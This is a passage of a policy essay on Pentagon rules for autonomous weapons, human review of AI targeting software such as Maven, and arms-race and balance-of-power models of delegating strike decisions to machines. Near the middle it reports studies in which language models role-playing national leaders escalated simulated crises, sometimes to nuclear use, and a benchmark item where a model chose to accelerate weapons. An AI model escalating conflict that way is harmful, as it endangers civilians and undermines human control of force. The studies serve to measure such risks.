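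Several kinds of weapon, however, are exempt from senior review. One is supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at equipment and not directly at people. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to networked defences whose supervisor is somewhere else. If the network fails and no supervisor is on site, the weapon may still fire, according to Breaking Defense. The revision also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous gun for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire at them without ever having gone through a senior review, because tanks count as equipment even with people inside.

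The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver removes the step at which three officials could refuse, though the separate requirement for testing still applies. Officials are most likely to find an urgent need during a war, when pressure to field a weapon is greatest.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", which was then seven years old. Either no program had met the conditions or officials had waived the review for those that did. By 2023 the Pentagon would no longer comment on specific weapons, according to a campaigner who had asked. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, from June 2026, reports that the department has still disclosed little about how it has applied the process. The 2019 statement remains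 the last clear public answer, but it doesn't show whether any weapon has undergone the review since.

Congress should now know more than the public about lethal autonomous weapons, because the 2025 defense authorization act requires an annual report on their approval and deployment through 2029. The 2026 act also requires notice of waivers. According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the notice must reach the defense committees within 30 days and include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

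A review can restrain people even if no program has undergone it. A program manager who dreads asking three senior officials for permission may keep an operator in the design from the start. But the exemptions and the exclusion of early research could also explain an absence of reviews, without restraining anyone. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes prototypes and field experiments, and the most advanced autonomous programs were then still in that phase.

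### How a pass becomes a baseline

The 2023 revision made the review process clearer by adding a flowchart and an advisory working group. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense he thought the revision was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers", since they would now know which requirements they had to meet. Scharre, who welcomed the change, said that under the old version it was unclear even whom to talk to. A vague procedure can discourage a cautious official from applying, so clear rules may lead to more autonomous weapons as well as better-tested ones.

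Once a weapon has passed review, the next request is easier, because the directive requires no new senior review for a variant that is not substantially different. Engineers have good reason to work this way, since retesting every part after each change would waste money better spent on the part that changed.

Approving a system step by step can go wrong when a step removes a person from the decision. Suppose testers approve a drone's steering, then its ability to follow a target, then a model that marks vehicles for a pilot to confirm. When somebody proposes letting the drone attack without confirmation, every component already has a record of success, so the request appears to be a small change to a well-tested system.

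But the earlier tests included the pilot. If the model marks 1,000 vehicles and 50 of them are not valid targets, a pilot who catches 45 of those mistakes lets five wrong attacks through. Without the pilot there would be 50, even though the model is as accurate as certified. A force that wants to remove the pilot needs new trials of the complete weapon without one, with a much stricter standard for the model. Officials can demand these trials during the directive's senior review, unless the weapon is exempt or someone waives the review.

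### When people agree with the machine

Advocates of removing the person could also cite the person's own record. Suppose a targeting staff reviews 10,000 recommendations and rejects 100. People have then agreed with the software 99 percent of the time, and a commander may wonder why the force still pays for the review. But a low rejection rate can mean either accurate software or careless reviewers. If reviewers never reject a good recommendation, all three of these situations produce the same 99 percent:

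| Wrong recommendations in 10,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |

The record even improves when reviewers defer more to the machine. If those in the last row caught only 1 percent of the mistakes, agreement would rise to 99.9 percent with no change in the software.

The record does contain some information. In every row, dropping the reviewers would let 100 more wrong recommendations through. A commander could fairly conclude that the reviewers in the last row catch few errors compared with the number they miss. The remedy there would be to fix the review or withdraw the software, but a commander who looked only at the agreement rate might remove the reviewers instead.

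Agreement is much better evidence when people decide before they see the machine's answer. Two judges who are each right 90 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on a yes-or-no question 82 percent of the time. If a blind comparison showed 99 percent agreement, either both are right more than 90 percent of the time or they are making the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a danger in targeting, where a person and a program that both used the old file on the school at Minab could have agreed, without seeing each other's answers, that it was a military building.

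The comparison also changes if people get out of practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference can erode operators' ability to make complex assessments on their own. A test held after five years of deferring to a machine might correctly find that it outperforms its operators, partly because relying on it has weakened their skills. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's defense bill includes a proposal from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton for the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills.

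The use of agreement rates to remove reviewers remains a prediction. The Pentagon has not published such a rate for Maven, and its officials still describe human approval as permanent or at least necessary. But they do compare people with software. In 2024, Central Command found that people were often better than software at recommending weapons.

### Software that no weapons review covers

Decision-support software can gain functions without any of these reviews, because the directive applies only to weapons. Maven, for example, gained language models and a tool that ranks weapons for a target. If Maven had been an autonomous weapon, changes that large to its algorithms or missions could have required a new senior review, but as decision-support software it did not need a retest under the directive. The Pentagon may have tested the additions under other rules, but in March 2026 Feinberg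 was still describing rigorous testing standards as a future benefit.

Testing each tool separately would also miss errors that build up across a chain of tools. One program might find a vehicle, another identify its owner, a third rank it as a target and a fourth pick the weapon. If each is right 99 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all four will be right about 96 percent of the time, so at least one will be wrong in about one case out of 25. People between the steps may catch the error, or it may pass uncorrected into the next program. Just Security makes the related point that future weapons may be parts of a larger network, with most of the autonomy outside the weapon itself.

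The proposals differ in how far they would extend the weapons rules. CSIS would treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require a legal review of decision-support software as a "means or method of warfare" and would require logs that let investigators reconstruct its reasoning. They also want more testing now, before a Pentagon team finishes the standard framework for assessing AI models that Congress ordered in the 2026 defense act. Their approach seems easier to apply, since a full senior review of every new Maven function would either overwhelm three busy officials or become a formality.

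### The rules and the testers since 2025

The Pentagon has been cutting the office that checks its tests. That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees trials in realistic conditions and approves the test plans for major programs. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The armed services run most of the trials, so testing would continue, but fewer people outside the services would examine the results.

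President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". At the same time, it requires rigorous testing for AI across the national security agencies, which would include decision-support software, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for that testing. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. But for software that isn't a weapon, it creates no counterpart to the senior review, so it is unclear who could refuse to field a targeting tool that tested badly.

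The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Horowitz had explained in 2023 that the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only every ten years. Annual reviews would let officials respond to new technology much sooner, but they would also give anyone who wants looser rules more chances to push for them.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine veteran, objected to the pace. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations made by decision-support software. He also raised the less familiar danger that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. More trials without enemy interference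 would do little to prevent this, because the enemy would be searching for an input that makes the weapon fail.

The letter asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published about a week after the letter, reported that Gallego had not heard back. A defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong, since the directive also covers weapons that work without a human in the loop. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. He still thought it could be useful for Congress to put the human role into law.

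The deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, but as of early December 2026 the 2023 version still appears to be the only public one. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules might stay secret either way. By law, the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

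In June, the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a rival text, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of it into its annual defense bill. As introduced, the Act would write the review process into law and extend it to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. Each approval would expire after three years, which would force another review of a system that had changed through many small updates, although a model can change a great deal in that time.

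Other parts of the bill are weaker than the directive. The under secretary for research, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would conduct the reviews and consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The policy office would lose its power to refuse approval. The bill also exempts "systems that are not weapon systems", the same exclusion that keeps decision-support software out of the directive. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this exempts most of the targeting software the bill would otherwise cover, which would defeat one of the bill's main purposes.

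One exception would let test results justify removing a person. It would allow a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if the secretary finds, after a review, that it is "safer and more reliable" than approved alternatives with continuous human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the defense committees, and any one of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. This standard is sensible if the comparison is fair. If the supervised alternative had tired operators, a confusing screen and 20 seconds for each decision, the unsupervised weapon might meet the standard without being very safe.

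The bill would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that all covered systems work against realistic adversaries. That would add substantially to its work while it is losing staff and money. The Arms Control Association called the Senate text's path through the full Congress uncertain, and the House committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon.

### The cost of waiting

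Delays in fixing software can also kill people. In 1991 the software that corrected Patriot's timing error reached Dhahran the day after a Scud killed 28 American soldiers there. If reviewers treat every update as a threat, known faults could stay in place for months.

Hegseth has applied this reasoning to defences against drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 28 September 2026 requires officials who review such equipment to treat delays as operational risks. The memorandum also sets up a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments and orders a single approval process. For systems that have already passed testing, this process would cut authorization time from months to days or weeks. Sharing earlier results makes sense when two bases want the same radar, but it makes less sense if the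 second base is beside an airport, where the radar may pose different hazards.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected version, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. A refusal therefore goes on record immediately, while the harm from a careless approval may appear much later or go unnoticed. The Senate committee's bill would help correct that imbalance with a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

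Whether a delay for testing is worthwhile depends on what the test might find. Suppose a new defence would save two lives a month, and testing delays it by six months, so 12 people die who would have been saved. If an undetected flaw would eventually kill 40 people, testing saves lives overall only if there is more than a 30 percent chance that the flaw exists and the test will expose it. That chance may be tiny for a simple jammer, but both the chance and the number of possible deaths could be much higher for a gun that picks its own targets near civilian aircraft.

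Faster fielding can also produce better data, because a real enemy uses tricks that testers would not think of. At 1,000 targets a day, a targeting system would handle 3,000 cases in three days. Those cases are useful as trials only if somebody finds out which ones the system got wrong, which is often difficult after a strike. They also expose people to the errors that the data should help to prevent.

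A force can avoid some of that danger by running the autonomous mode in the background. Operators make every decision without seeing the software's choice, and investigators examine the cases where the two differ and a sample of those where they agree. Three thousand engagements recorded this way would be much stronger evidence than 3,000 approvals of the machine's suggestions. The force would need to start again, or at least compare versions, whenever it updated the model.

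## What arms-race theory predicts

Recording thousands of engagements in the background takes time, and a force that waits for the results may fear that its rival has not waited. Arms-race theory uses simple models to work out where such fears lead. Most of these models are about missiles, warships or military budgets, but we can apply them here by treating delegation as the quantity that states race over. Delegation is the share of decisions along the kill chain that machines make without waiting for a person, from 0 (people make every decision) to 1 (machines make them all).

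### Richardson's equations

The best-known model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations about the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the levels of arms in two countries, they change at the rates

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

As Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, each country adds arms in reaction to its rival's, holds back because of the burden of its own, and has a constant grievance that pushes it to arm whatever the rival does. For delegation, the terms in the first equation would mean:

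| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ky | Reaction: the more the rival delegates, the faster this country follows |
| −ax | Restraint: the more this country delegates, the more cost and accident risk hold it back |
| g | Standing ambition: the push to delegate that would exist without a rival |

Richardson attributed restraint in an arms race to the fatigue that heavy spending causes in a country. Delegating tasks to AI can save money by cutting staff, so most of the restraint on delegation would have to come from accidents or from commanders' fear of them.

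Suppose the countries are identical, with a = 1 and g = 0.2, and both start at zero. If k = 0.5, each settles at 0.4, where reaction (0.2) plus ambition (0.2) equals restraint (0.4). If k = 1.2, reaction always outweighs restraint, so neither country settles.

| Time | Delegation if k = 0.5 | Delegation if k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1 (the maximum) |

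The model doesn't specify a unit of time, so it could be a year or a decade. In general, the countries settle if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint on the two sides outweighs reaction. The theory can therefore predict either stability or growth, depending on numbers that nobody has measured for delegation.

Even if neither country reacted to the other (k = 0), each would settle at 0.2, so ambition accounts for half the delegation in the stable case. Better software can also raise the resting point. If it makes accidents rarer and a falls from 1 to 0.7, the resting point rises from 0.4 to 1, even though neither country fears the other more. An accident would have the opposite effect, as happened in 2003 when American commanders took authority back from Patriot.

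Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even when each pair is stable. If each country reacts to both of the others with k = 0.5, its combined reaction exactly cancels its restraint, and ambition then raises delegation by 0.2 per unit of time until it reaches the maximum. American planners watch both China and Russia, so the two-country case may make stability look more likely than it is.

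Slow reactions can also destabilize an arms race. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds a time lag and finds that even countries with enough restraint no longer settle at a stable level of arms once the lag passes a threshold. Beyond that threshold, each country keeps correcting for a gap that has already closed, and the lead passes back and forth in growing swings. For k = 0.5, the threshold is about 1.05 units of time. The paper also corrects an earlier result that put the threshold three times too high.

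That result depends on an assumption that may not hold for software. In the model, a country responds late to both its own level of arms and its rival's. If its own level restrained it without delay, no delay in responding to its rival could destabilize the case with k = 0.5. A force can know its own control settings immediately but may learn about its own accidents slowly.

Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances before 1914, which grew exponentially, and took that growth as support. But exponential growth is weak evidence that countries are reacting to each other, because a military-industrial lobby inside each country could also produce it. In a review of later work, Smith finds only limited evidence of stable relationships of the kind the equations describe. India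 and Pakistan looked like the best example from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

### Two games with the same choices

Game theory assumes that people deliberate before choosing. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval of strikes or delegate it to AI. In the tables, A's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better.

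Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Stag hunt:

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by delegating, whatever B does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). The same is true of B, so both delegate and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, describes limits on autonomous weapons in these terms. A defence minister's worst case is to accept limits while the rival quietly accelerates. In the printed example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. One answer from each model is too few to generalise from, but a staff that asked a language model for advice on this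 question might get different answers from different suppliers' models.

The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau, which Jervis uses in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but each may run off after a smaller animal if he doubts the others. In this game, state A's best outcome is for both states to keep human approval, and A delegates only out of fear that state B will.

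Verification, or checking what the other side is doing, therefore has different effects in the two games. In the stag hunt, if A believes with probability p that B will keep approval, A expects 1 + 3p from keeping it and 2 + p from delegating, so keeping approval is better when p is above one half. Inspectors who raised A's confidence from 40 to 60 percent would change A's decision without any threat or punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would delegate even if certain that B was keeping approval, because delegating yields 4 instead of 3.

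Verification can still help in a prisoner's dilemma if the states play it repeatedly. With these payoffs, a state that secretly delegates gains 1 in each round until its rival finds out, then loses 1 in each round in which the rival delegates in return. The sooner the rival finds out, the less the state gains by cheating. But verification helps only if the rival can punish cheating and both states care about later rounds, and a state that expects to win the war in a week may not care about them.

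Which game two states are in depends mostly on whether it is better to be the only one that delegates. If an autonomous swarm beats a supervised one, they are probably in a prisoner's dilemma. If the autonomous swarm mostly hits its own side, the payoffs look more like a stag hunt, or there may be no dilemma because keeping human approval is better whatever the rival does. That last case is close to what Goldfarb and Lindsay expect. The answer can also differ between weapons. Two navies that both let short-range guns fire at incoming missiles without approval are probably both better off, so nobody needs to prevent it.

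### Mild dilemmas and sudden fears

Jervis described the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. He argued that the dilemma is sometimes mild. States cooperate more easily when being exploited does them little harm, when exploiting others gains them little, and when each expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence has the advantage over attack, and if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

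A ship's automatic gun does well on both of those last conditions. It has a short range, and a rival can see that it threatens only what comes close to the ship. A drone that searches a wide area for vehicles does badly on both. Targeting software is hard to classify, because the same program that ranks targets for a counter-attack can rank them for a surprise attack. A rival who learned that Maven had become twice as fast could not tell which use the United States intended.

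*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) applies the security dilemma to speed. One state automates to react faster, its rivals feel less safe and automate too, and eventually the fighting moves too fast for people to control. No state gains a lasting advantage, and all of them find it harder to limit or end a war. Scharre compares this to financial markets, where high-speed trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Financial regulators can force every trader to accept automatic pauses, but states have no regulator that can do the same. His argument assumes that speed is worth having even when it comes with worse decisions, and Robert Work also worried that this might be true.

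Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, though, who argued that competing can be rational even if it makes a rival less safe and the rival will respond. For example, it may deter an attack. Scharre also says that commanders' distrust of unreliable weapons restrains the trend he fears.

In a crisis, fear can compound within hours. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents who understand their predicament could still fall victim to it because each fears what the other fears. A "multiplier" effect might increase a small initial chance of attack.

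A simple example (not Schelling's own model) shows how this could work. Suppose each side has a 5 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and adds 0.8 times the chance it thinks the other side will attack. Both probabilities settle at 5/(1 − 0.8), or 25 percent. Suppose also that a side loses 100 if it is hit first, 20 if it strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. Striking first then has the lower expected loss once the chance of being attacked exceeds 20 percent, so an attack is justified at 25 percent, though it would not have been at the original 5 percent.

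Delegation could make both parts of this calculation worse. Fast autonomous weapons might make the first blow more decisive, which would make striking first more attractive compared with waiting. They might also leave no time for a phone call that would calm both sides. Rendall and colleagues add that fears of an AI-assisted first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack. However, automation that lets a force survive a first blow and retaliate would make waiting safer, which was one argument for the Soviet Perimeter system.

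Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and violent or nuclear actions were rare but did occur. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar risks, and better reasoning did not remove them. Both studies gave the models authority that no armed force is known to have given them, and today's models may behave differently. The results are a reason to keep such models away from decisions on escalation, but they provide no estimate of how likely a war would be.

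### Trading safety for speed

States can also race to field a technology before they have made it safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, though they say the model also suits other races with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. The number e measures enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

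Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams, the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). With two teams and e = μ = 1, each chooses s = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

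If every team's capability is public, the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows. With the same numbers, the average gap between two teams is one third, so the leader's average safety is one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

| Case, with e = 1 | Disaster risk, no information | Disaster risk, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% |
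| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 (skill matters more) | 0% | 42% |

This is sometimes an argument for secrecy about capability, but not about human oversight. The public information in the model is how capable each team is, not how much safety it has chosen. Inspectors who checked whether a rival still had people reviewing its strikes would provide information about safety, and the model assumes that nobody can make an agreement based on that. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust, or agreeing to leave the equilibrium together, would reduce the danger.

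The result also depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race in which luck also affects who wins. A state has little reason to cut safety when a small lead barely improves its chance of winning. Public information about capabilities is then usually safer than private information, because a state that sees it is far behind may try less hard. Public information increases the risk only when small leads are decisive and the rivals are hostile and close in capability. Those conditions might hold when two drone swarms meet in the air, but they fit a war that lasts years less well.

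Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause the disaster too. This may fit military AI better, since an accident by either side could start a war. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it chooses to be less cautious. In the no-information case above, if both states' safety counts equally and the best score again wins for certain, each state chooses a quarter of full safety, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

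A state that is behind is not necessarily the most reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model from the research organization GovAI, such a state does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable.

These models suit some kinds of delegation much better than others. Software that wrongly marks a truck as a target may kill the people inside, but it doesn't ruin both countries, so the state that fields it bears only part of the harm and may take even less care than the models suggest. There may also be no single prize for the winner. Armed forces also cut corners when they have no rival to beat. Scharre describes how schedule pressure led the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 Americans. The program manager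 blamed a funding deadline.

### What a rival can see

Every model so far assumes that states know something about each other, but human review is unusually hard to observe from outside. An enemy can count the strikes in a day but can't easily tell whether 200 people checked the targets or 20, or whether they took ten minutes or ten seconds. If rivals respond to what they see, they will respond to the pace of strikes. A state could match its rival's pace by cutting review time while still having a person approve every strike. In that case, a race would make human review less thorough before it produced autonomous weapons.

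States may also arm in response to capabilities their rivals don't have. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force estimated in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The American arsenal still grew to more than 1,000 by 1965. Satellites can photograph missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count and that even its developers measure its abilities badly.

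Arms inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by treaty. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable measurement shows whether a person made a decision. Checking a drone for a modem or cable shows only whether a pilot could have stepped in after launch. Russia's later V2U drones, for example, had no modem, so nobody could have.

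A software update could also remove a weapon's requirement for approval the day after an inspector confirmed it. A cautious state would therefore give more weight to what a rival's weapon could do than to its current settings. In Richardson's equation, y would become the amount of delegation the rival could switch on, which is likely to be higher than the amount it uses.

The same flexibility could also calm a race. A state that has tested an automatic mode but keeps it switched off need not use it first for fear that a rival will. If the rival suddenly switched to automatic operation, the state would be at a disadvantage for hours or days, rather than the years it would take to build a new weapon. That reduces the harm from being exploited, which is one of Jervis's conditions for a mild security dilemma. It helps only if the state would survive until it could switch over, and the unused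 mode may itself frighten the rival.

States could try to make their restraint believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It distinguishes signals that put the state at some disadvantage, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, from measures that make the feared action difficult or impossible. Signals have two problems, according to the paper. A promise may not bind a state once AI has made it much stronger, and the people who made it may leave office. Both problems apply to a promise to keep people in charge of strikes, especially in a war the state is losing. Leaving out the hardware that a drone needs to pick targets would be more convincing than a promise, but a headquarters can't leave out its computers, because it needs them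 for other work.

### Whether to call it an arms race

Scharre takes the danger of military AI competition seriously but objects to calling it an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rivals, caused by their competition. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 25. The United States spent an estimated $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition".

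A rough check for 2025 and 2026 supports him on his own definition. One percent of a defence budget of between $850 billion and $1 trillion is $8.5 billion to $10 billion. Starting from $5 billion in 2020, that is growth of about 9 to 15 percent a year before inflation, though the rate is only approximate because the two AI figures may not cover the same things. Growth that fast across the whole budget would look like an arms race, but AI is only a hundredth of the budget. If the whole budget rose from just over $700 billion to $1 trillion in six years, it would have grown by about 6 percent a year before inflation. The $2.3 billion that the Pentagon requested for Maven and a related system for 2027 would be about a quarter of 1 percent of a trillion-dollar budget. The definition also requires a rival's spending to surge, and these figures cover only the United States. CEPA's *AI and Arms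 Races* cautions that an AI race can be measured in so many ways that a careful selection of measures can support almost any story.

Military spending is a poor measure of how much states delegate to machines. Fitting a $100 guidance module to each of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine built in 2024 would have cost at most $200 million. Removing a human reviewer costs nothing and saves a salary. Two states could hand over most of their decisions to machines without a noticeable change in either budget. Scharre partly allows for this. He borrows a broader meaning of "arms race" from biology, where predators and prey evolve in response to each other, and accepts that an "arms race in speed" is possible in that sense. He is probably right about the budgets, but that gives little reason to expect human review to continue.

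Calling the competition a race may also affect what states do. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that military AI has no finish line and that rivals soon copy any advance, so a lead brings only brief rewards. If so, the models with a single large prize overstate the incentive to cut safety. But officials who believe in the race may create one, because each side then treats the other's spending as proof of hostile intent, which raises k in Richardson's model. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. They expect such pressure to lead officials to hand too much to machines.

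The American record so far fits standing ambition at least as well as it fits reaction to a rival. The United States developed and used Maven against Islamic State, armed groups in Iraq and Syria, and Iran, none of which is known to have had a targeting system that could match it. If y in the equation were these enemies' delegation of decisions to machines, it would explain almost none of Maven's growth. American planners may have been reacting to China instead, but they could hardly observe how China's system used human review. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether American forces hand over decisions to machines faster after learning that China has done so, and neither government publishes the information needed to find out.

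## What balance-of-power theory predicts

Balance-of-power theory explains how states try to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. It starts from how strength is distributed among all the relevant states, whereas arms-race models follow how rivals react to each other.

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). John Mearsheimer, a theorist of the same school, summarizes its two assumptions in *Reckless States and Realism*: no authority stands above states, and states want above all to survive. Waltz deduced that each state will try to stay somewhat stronger than its likely rivals. A state that falls behind can build up its own forces (*internal balancing*) or join other states against the strongest one (*external balancing*).

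Suppose state A has 1,000 drone pilots, B has 300 and C has 800, and each pilot flies one drone at a time. If B fears A, it can train 700 more pilots or ally with C for a combined total of 1,100. In balance-of-power theory, B may welcome C's growth because a stronger C helps to hold A back. Richardson's equations have no term for an ally, and in their three-country version C's growth alarms B just as A's does.

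### Allies, numbers and risk

B could also let its drones choose their own targets, so each pilot could launch four at once. Suppose a drone working alone is half as effective as one with a pilot.

| What B does | B's side, in piloted drones | A's side |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 1,000 |
| Allies with C | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Allies with C, but C has only an even chance of fighting | 700 on average | 1,000 |
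| Delegates | 600 | 1,000 |
| Delegates, and A does the same | 600 | 2,000 |

B can keep human approval and still match A if it has a dependable ally, but without one it may accept a clumsier weapon because the weapon doubles its strength. The theory therefore suggests that states with strong allies can limit autonomy, and that weaker states without allies will take more risks with it.

Delegation would double A's strength as well as B's, so the arithmetic does not make it a better choice for the weaker side. But A is already ahead, so it would risk hitting its own troops for an advantage it may not need. Once A copies B, the ratio returns to three to ten, so B loses its gain and both sides are left with less reliable weapons.

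Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, applies similar reasoning to nuclear forces in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A state confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike has little reason to automate warning or launch. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan have less reason for confidence and might be more tempted to automate. Horowitz thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could follow from its weak conventional forces. The United States, by contrast, chose to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber. He says future evidence will have to settle the question.

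### Copying the winner

Waltz also expected competition to make armed forces more alike, because a state that doesn't adopt a successful method risks losing to one that does. Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, develops this into a theory of military imitation and tests it on Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which remodelled their armies on European ones. The model changed depending on who had won recent wars. Chile hired German instructors in the 1880s, after Germany had beaten France, and Brazil brought in a French mission after the First World War, which France had helped win.

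According to the think tank Defense Priorities, states that compete too hard provoke diplomatic or military pushback, while those that don't compete face threats and demands. Applied to AI, this predicts that states will copy one another cautiously, and only after another state's war gives them a reason to.

Not all states copy their rivals' military innovations, and those that do copy at different speeds. Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains these differences with *adoption-capacity theory*. A state needs the money to buy or build a new capability and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, the ships on which its admirals had made their careers. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships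 and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy the two navies and failed.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applies the theory to AI. He expected Project Maven, software that sorts drone video, to be easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's status. He expected swarms of cheap drones that replace crewed aircraft to be much harder to adopt, because fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force. He also expected AI to spread quickly if armed forces could adapt commercial software, and slowly if the useful versions came only from military laboratories.

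The same two costs can be estimated for each kind of change in the machine's role:

| What a force might copy | Money | Disruption | Likely spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software like Maven | Moderate | Small | Fast |
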